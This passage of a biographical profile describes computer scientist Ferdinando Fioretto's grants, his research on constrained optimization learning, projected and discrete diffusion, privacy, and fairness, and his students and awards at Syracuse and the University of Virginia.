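| NSF, with Georgia Tech | $500,000 | October 2020 to September 2024 | Learning for power systems |
| NSF, with Georgia Tech | $500,000 | October 2021 to September 2025 | Privacy and fairness in decisions |
| NSF CAREER | $515,403 | March 2022 to February 2027 | Constrained optimization learning |
| Google | $60,000 | June 2022 | Fairness of private decisions |
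| Amazon | $55,000 | January 2023 | Unequal effects of private machine learning |

Constrained optimization learning covers two related tasks. One is to train a neural network to solve optimization problems itself, as Fioretto had done for power grids with the Lagrangian dual method. Kotary calls this "Learning to Optimize" in the doctoral thesis *End-to-End Learning for Constrained Optimization*, which Fioretto supervised.

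The other task is to place an optimization solver inside the network, so that training improves the final decision and not just the forecast behind it. Suppose that route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 32. A forecast of 20 minutes for A and 25 for B is badly wrong, but it still leads a driver to choose A, the faster route. A forecast of 32 for A and 31 for B is much more accurate, so training on forecast error alone would favor it, even though it leads the driver to choose B, which takes two minutes longer.

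Training on the decision is harder because a small change in a forecast usually doesn't change the chosen route, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. When the route does change, it jumps from one option to another, and there is no usable gradient at that point. Researchers therefore look for smooth substitutes for the choice.

*End-to-End Constrained Optimization Learning* (2021), a survey by James Kotary, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Bryan Wilder, reviews ways of combining solvers with machine learning. These methods are meant to give fast, approximate answers to problems that are slow to solve exactly. The survey appeared a year before the CAREER grant began and acknowledges the earlier NSF grant for power systems, but its title is almost the same as the CAREER project's.

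In Syracuse University's announcement of the award, Fioretto described a project with three parts. His team would look for classes of problems that a network can approximate closely in near real time. It would also try to establish which kinds of constraint a network can satisfy. His example was a ride-sharing service that must not send a passenger to a full car. A conventional solver easily satisfies such a constraint, but a network may not. The power-grid networks of 2019 still violated constraints by small amounts.

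The remaining part concerns training data, which can take a long time to produce because each example is a problem that must first be solved. On the largest power grid in the 2019 tests, one solution took 8 seconds, so 10,000 would take about 22 hours on a single machine. Fioretto proposed new ways of choosing examples so that a network could learn from fewer of them without giving worse answers.

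### Other honors and the privacy workshop

In 2021 the Association for Constraint Programming gave Fioretto its first Early Career Researcher Award. The citation covered his work on distributed constraint problems, constraint-based privacy, fairness, and applications in energy, mobility and census data. The same year, the Italian Scientists and Scholars in North America Foundation (ISSNAF) gave him the Mario Gerla Young Investigator Award, which honors early-career Italian computer scientists working in North America. ISSNAF's *Advancing AI with Privacy, Fairness, and Optimization* (2021) describes his work on aligning algorithms with social values and on learning to solve large optimization problems.

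The 2021 paper on private decisions won the 2022 Caspar Bowden Award, an annual prize for research in privacy-enhancing technologies. According to Syracuse University's *Electrical Engineering and Computer Science Professor Receives Award for Outstanding Research*, the judges praised the paper's theoretical framework and the practical importance of the problem it addresses. Fioretto said at the time that his group was working with policymakers on when and how to adopt its solutions.

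The Google and Amazon awards also supported the fairness research. Google's Research Scholar award was for a project on the equity of private decisions, and Amazon's was for work on the unintended unequal effects of private machine learning. Amazon Science's *Toward Understanding the Unintended Disparate Impacts of Differentially Private Machine Learning Systems* lists the award in its fall 2021 round. The CV lists the honor under 2022 and the money under January 2023, so the three dates probably refer to the application round, the announcement and the payment, respectively.

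Fioretto's optimization research earned him an invitation to give an Early Career Spotlight talk at IJCAI in 2022. The accompanying paper, *Integrating Machine Learning and Optimization to Boost Decision Making*, reviewed his group's methods for quickly finding approximate solutions to problems in areas such as supply chains, electricity grids and organ exchanges.

Fioretto organized the first workshop on Privacy Preserving Artificial Intelligence with Van Hentenryck and Rachel Cummings at the AAAI conference in 2020, soon after he arrived at Syracuse. Cummings had co-written a 2019 paper proving that, under the strictest form of differential privacy, no classifier can guarantee equal true positive rates across groups and still do better than giving everyone the same answer. The workshop became annual, and Van Hentenryck remained a co-organizer through 2023.

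## The University of Virginia and the RAISE group, since 2023

In August 2023 Fioretto moved to the computer science department at the University of Virginia. James Kotary and My Dinh, who had begun their doctorates with him at Syracuse, finished them in Virginia. In June 2026 Fioretto still described himself on his website as an assistant professor.

He leads the Responsible AI for Science and Engineering (RAISE) group. Its work is on getting generative models to comply with constraints, physical principles and safety standards, and on privacy and fairness in both machine learning and decisions about people. The applications often come from the physical sciences, energy and public policy, as Fioretto writes in *Responsible AI for Science and Engineering (RAISE) Group*.

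### Projected diffusion

A diffusion model generates an image, text or design by removing noise step by step. Its outputs resemble its training examples, which may be enough for a picture, but a robot's path is useless if it hits a wall. Training only on examples that obey the rules does not ensure that the outputs will obey them, because generation is partly random. Engineers had mostly tried giving the model the requirement as an extra input, which does not guarantee that the output meets it, or correcting the finished output, which can spoil it.

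*Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, NeurIPS 2024) made the correction part of the generation process. Jacob Christopher is one of Fioretto's doctoral students, and Stephen Baek, a Virginia colleague, supplied the data for a materials experiment. The CAREER award helped fund the work.

In the kind of diffusion model they used, a neural network s learns which direction would make a noisy sample more like real data at each noise level t. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and repeats the following update many times while the noise level falls:

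z = x + γ·s(x, t) + √(2γ)·ε

Here x is the current sample, γ is a step size that shrinks towards zero, and ε is fresh random noise. An ordinary diffusion model takes z as its next sample. Projected diffusion first moves z to the nearest permitted point:

next x = the y in C that minimizes ‖y − z‖²

C is the set of outputs that satisfy the constraints. Fioretto and Van Hentenryck had repaired noisy census counts in the same way, but only once, at the end.

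Suppose, for example, that the output is a pair of numbers that must add up to 10:

1. A denoising step gives (7, 5), which adds up to 12. The nearest permitted pair is (6, 4).
2. The next denoising step starts from (6, 4) and gives (6.4, 4.2), which adds up to 10.6. The nearest permitted pair is (6.1, 3.9).
3. The process continues, and the corrections become smaller as the denoising steps do.

Correcting early lets the network adjust the rest of the output. If a program moves an object in a half-formed image, later steps can redraw the background around it, whereas moving the object in a finished image leaves a visible patch.

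Christopher and colleagues proved that, once a sample is close enough to its target, a step from a corrected point breaks the constraints no more on average than a step from an uncorrected one. The proof assumes that C is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted outputs is also permitted. In many practical problems, C is not convex. For example, if one path passes to the left of a pillar and another to the right, the path halfway between them hits it. For such problems, the evidence for the method is experimental.

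One of these experiments was on path planning. The model had to produce a series of points that, joined by straight lines, led from a start to a goal without touching an obstacle. Christopher and colleagues used two sets of maps and varied the start and goal. They also added obstacles that were absent during training, so some of the training paths now ran straight through them. The comparison was with Motion Planning Diffusion, an existing model for the task, both alone and with an optimization solver that started from its output. These are the results for a single attempt:

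| Method | Success, maps 1 | Success, maps 2 | Path length, maps 1 | Path length, maps 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 100% | 2.21 | 2.05 |
| Motion Planning Diffusion | 77.1% | 53.3% | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| Motion Planning Diffusion, then a solver | 77.1% | 53.3% | 2.08 | 2.09 |

Adding the solver did not help at all, which supports correcting the path while it is being generated. The differences in length are small compared with the variation in the results. But a single attempt is a hard test for the older approach, whose users typically generate many paths and keep one that works.

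The materials experiment started from small patches of one microscope image. The model had to produce structures with levels of porosity that the patches did not contain. Projected diffusion met each target exactly. A model that received the target as an extra input produced equally good images but often missed the target. Correcting the images only at the end of generation visibly damaged them. In a test on human motion, figures generated with projection never sank through the floor or floated above it. They scored slightly worse for realism than those of a comparable model without projection (0.71 against 0.63, where lower is better).

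The main drawback is computing time, since every correction is itself an optimization problem. Christopher and colleagues suggest starting the corrections partway through the process, or beginning each one from the previous solution. They do not resolve how to express complicated constraints for large models that perform many tasks.

### From images to text

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes it hard to enforce a rule about the whole text. A discrete diffusion model fills in the entire text over several rounds. For every position, it keeps a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so a program can read off a complete draft in any round and check it.

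Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, used these drafts to apply projection to text. They replaced ordinary distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(x‖y) = Σ x(v)·log(x(v)/y(v))

At each position, x(v) is the model's probability for token v, and y(v) is the corrected probability. The method looks for the y with the smallest divergence from x among those whose most probable text obeys the rules. If the model gives 60% to a forbidden word and 40% to an allowed one, raising the allowed word to just over 50% is enough to make it the most probable.

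Like the choice of a route when a network is trained on decisions, the choice of the most probable word gives no usable gradient. Cardei and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of the choice and searched for the y that minimizes

D(x‖y) + Σᵢ (λᵢvᵢ + ½μᵢvᵢ²)

Here vᵢ is the amount by which the draft exceeds the limit for constraint i, or zero if the draft is within the limit. After each pass, λᵢ rises by μᵢvᵢ, and μᵢ also grows, up to a cap. If the limit on a toxicity score is 0.25 and a draft scores 0.40, then v is 0.15, and with μ = 2 the weight λ rises by 0.30. This is close to the Lagrangian dual method that Fioretto used in 2019 to train neural networks for power grids. In the newer work, the weights rise while the program generates a single text, so the model needs no retraining.

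Cardei and colleagues tested the method on limiting toxicity, designing molecules written as strings of characters, and following exact instructions about a text. They reported no violations in any test and up to 203.4% more new molecules with the required properties. However, a text can score below the toxicity limit and still offend a reader. There is also no general proof that the method will always find a permitted text, because rules about language are rarely convex.

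It is also slow. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which proposes another approach to the same problem, puts the computational overhead of the repeated search at 5 to 20 times.

Cardei and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS in 2025. Fioretto announced it together with a NeurIPS spotlight paper on physics-constrained diffusion. That paper is probably the one led by Stefano Zampini, a doctoral student from Genoa who visited the group in 2024.

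Other projects apply the same approach to new kinds of output. Jinhao Liang and Christopher worked with Fioretto and Sven Koenig on a paper about planning paths for several robots at once, which was accepted for the 2025 ICML conference. Every pair of robots must stay apart at every moment, and ten robots make 45 pairs. With this work, Fioretto returned to the multi-agent research of his doctorate. He and Koenig had co-written papers on distributed constraint optimization in 2018.

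In January 2026 Fioretto announced two papers for ICLR 2026, one on constrained diffusion for protein design and the other on training generative models for the decisions that depend on them. By May he had added preprints on computer code that must obey constraints and on flow matching, which, like diffusion, turns noise into data.

The group also uses diffusion to speed up ordinary language models. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together, which saves time whenever the draft is good. Christopher, Michael Cardei and colleagues used a diffusion model to write the drafts. *SpecDiff-2*, a follow-up with Jameson Sandler, appeared at the 2026 MLSys conference.

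### What "safety" means in this work

In the work on constrained generation, "safety" means that an output satisfies requirements that a program can check, such as that robots do not collide or that a toxicity score stays below its limit. Cardei and colleagues give the example of an automated laboratory, where a wrong unit of volume in the instructions could set off a dangerous reaction. Fioretto wrote in *Keynote*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, that designs that break physical laws or safety constraints may be "impractical, unstable, or even hazardous".

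This is a property of a model's output and does not depend on the model's goals, if it has any. The protection is only as good as the written rule. For example, a robot with an incomplete map can follow a path that satisfies every constraint and still hit a wall.

Fioretto also uses the word "safety" more broadly. His biography lists it with privacy and fairness as a principle for decision systems, and in October 2025 he announced new preprints on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user.

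### Privacy and fairness

Data minimization is the principle, common in privacy law, that an organization should collect and keep only the data it needs. Cuong Tran and Fioretto applied it to the use of trained models in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper. For example, if an applicant's income already settles a loan decision, the lender has no reason to ask for a medical or family history. In spring 2024 Fioretto spoke at Google about turning the legal principle into a formal one for machine learning. He published a paper on this subject with Prakhar Ganesh, Tran and Reza Shokri at the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability.

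Earlier work on pruning had shown that a technical shortcut can harm some groups of people more than others. At Virginia, Fioretto's group examined whether other shortcuts do the same, including low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a trained language model with relatively little computation. The method keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a compact correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, which has a million entries, a correction of rank 8 is the product of two smaller tables with 16,000 entries in total. Saswat Das led the study of the method's fairness, and Fioretto reported in March 2025 that it had won a best paper award at a workshop of the AAAI conference.

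Das and Sandler also worked with Fioretto on *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, a 2025 preprint on testing whether language model agents reveal private information. An assistant that books medical appointments may need a patient's diagnosis, but it should not reveal it to a stranger, even in response to a cleverly worded request. Differential privacy does not address this risk directly, because the assistant has access to the diagnosis. In January 2026 the group released *NeuroFilter*, a preprint on guardrails against such leaks.

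Court scheduling is the group's main project on fairness in public services. Dinh and Kotary wrote a 2024 preprint on it with Fioretto, Lauryn Gouldin of Syracuse, and William Yeoh, who has worked with Fioretto since New Mexico. In related work on rankings, Dinh used ordered weighted averages, which sort people's outcomes from worst to best and give the worst the most weight. If one schedule gives three people scores of 9, 9 and 3, and another gives them 7, 7 and 6, the first has the higher plain average, 7 to 6.7. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from worst to best, the second, more equal schedule scores higher, 6.5 to 6.

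In March 2024 Fioretto wrote an article for general readers in *The Conversation*, titled "Building fairness into AI is crucial – and hard to get right". His findings on privacy noise and pruning help explain why fairness is hard to achieve.

The privacy research also led to a book with Van Hentenryck, *Differential Privacy in Artificial Intelligence*. Fioretto's mid-2025 CV lists it as forthcoming, and he has since announced that it is free to read online. The book covers the theory of differential privacy, its use in machine learning and engineering, how to implement and test it, and the related law and ethics. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Juba Ziani released an introductory chapter in November 2024.

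### Students

In the mid-2025 CV, Fioretto gives these topics for the five doctoral students who had joined by 2024:

| Student | Start | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Vincenzo Di Vito | Fall 2022 | Machine learning that uses physics |
| Saswat Das | Fall 2023 | Responsible AI and differential privacy |
| Jacob Christopher | Fall 2023 | Generative AI for science, and safety |
| Jinhao Liang | Fall 2024 | Generative AI and differentiable optimization |
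| Michael Cardei | Fall 2024 | Language models, generative AI and safety |

Christopher had been Fioretto's master's student at Syracuse. Di Vito has continued the power-grid research. Fioretto reported that Di Vito's paper on optimization problems governed by differential equations was a spotlight at the 2025 ICLR conference. Such equations describe how a system changes over time, which matters because a grid must stay stable after a disturbance as well as meet demand at any given moment. Cardei received an honorable mention in the National Science Foundation's 2025 graduate fellowship competition. Sandler, Huu Binh Ta and Zehua Wang were due to start their doctorates that fall.

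Kotary graduated in fall 2024 and became a research scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. He has continued to publish with Fioretto, and their work includes a paper on learning to solve nested optimization problems for a 2026 conference on learning and control. Dinh graduated in spring 2025 with a dissertation on fair and scalable problem solving. The CV lists Dinh's next position as to be announced.

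### Grants and awards

Two NSF grants began in the month Fioretto arrived in Virginia. The main awards since then are listed here with the amounts and dates in the CV:

| Funder | Amount | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, with Yeoh and Gouldin | $600,000 | August 2023 to July 2026 | Fair and explainable court schedules |
| NSF, with Kyri Baker | $520,000 | August 2023 to July 2026 | Real-time optimal power flow |
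| University of Virginia, with David Evans | $60,000 | August 2024 to July 2025 | Privacy leaks from language models |
| LaCross Institute | $100,000 | June 2025 to May 2027 | Privacy and fairness in AI |
| DARPA | $100,000 | June 2025 | Constrained generative models |

Virginia's shares of the NSF grants were $350,000 for court schedules and $260,000 for power flow. Herold reported in *Assistant Professor Chirag Agarwal Awarded Fellowship in AI Research* (2025) that the LaCross Institute, a center at the university for the ethical use of AI in business, chose Fioretto and Max Biggs, of the university's business school, for a joint proposal. NVIDIA also gave Fioretto 150,000 hours on its graphics processors in 2025 for research on making language models faster.

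The money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, came with a Disruptive Idea Award for a paper by Christopher, Cardei, Liang and Fioretto on diffusion models that follow physical and logical rules. According to the University of Virginia's *CS Faculty and Students Won DARPA Disruptive Idea Award*, the agency gave $100,000 to each of five papers at NeuS 2025, a conference on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The awards are for bold, high-risk ideas, even when the methods or results are at an early stage, so this one is better evidence of the idea's promise than of how well it works.
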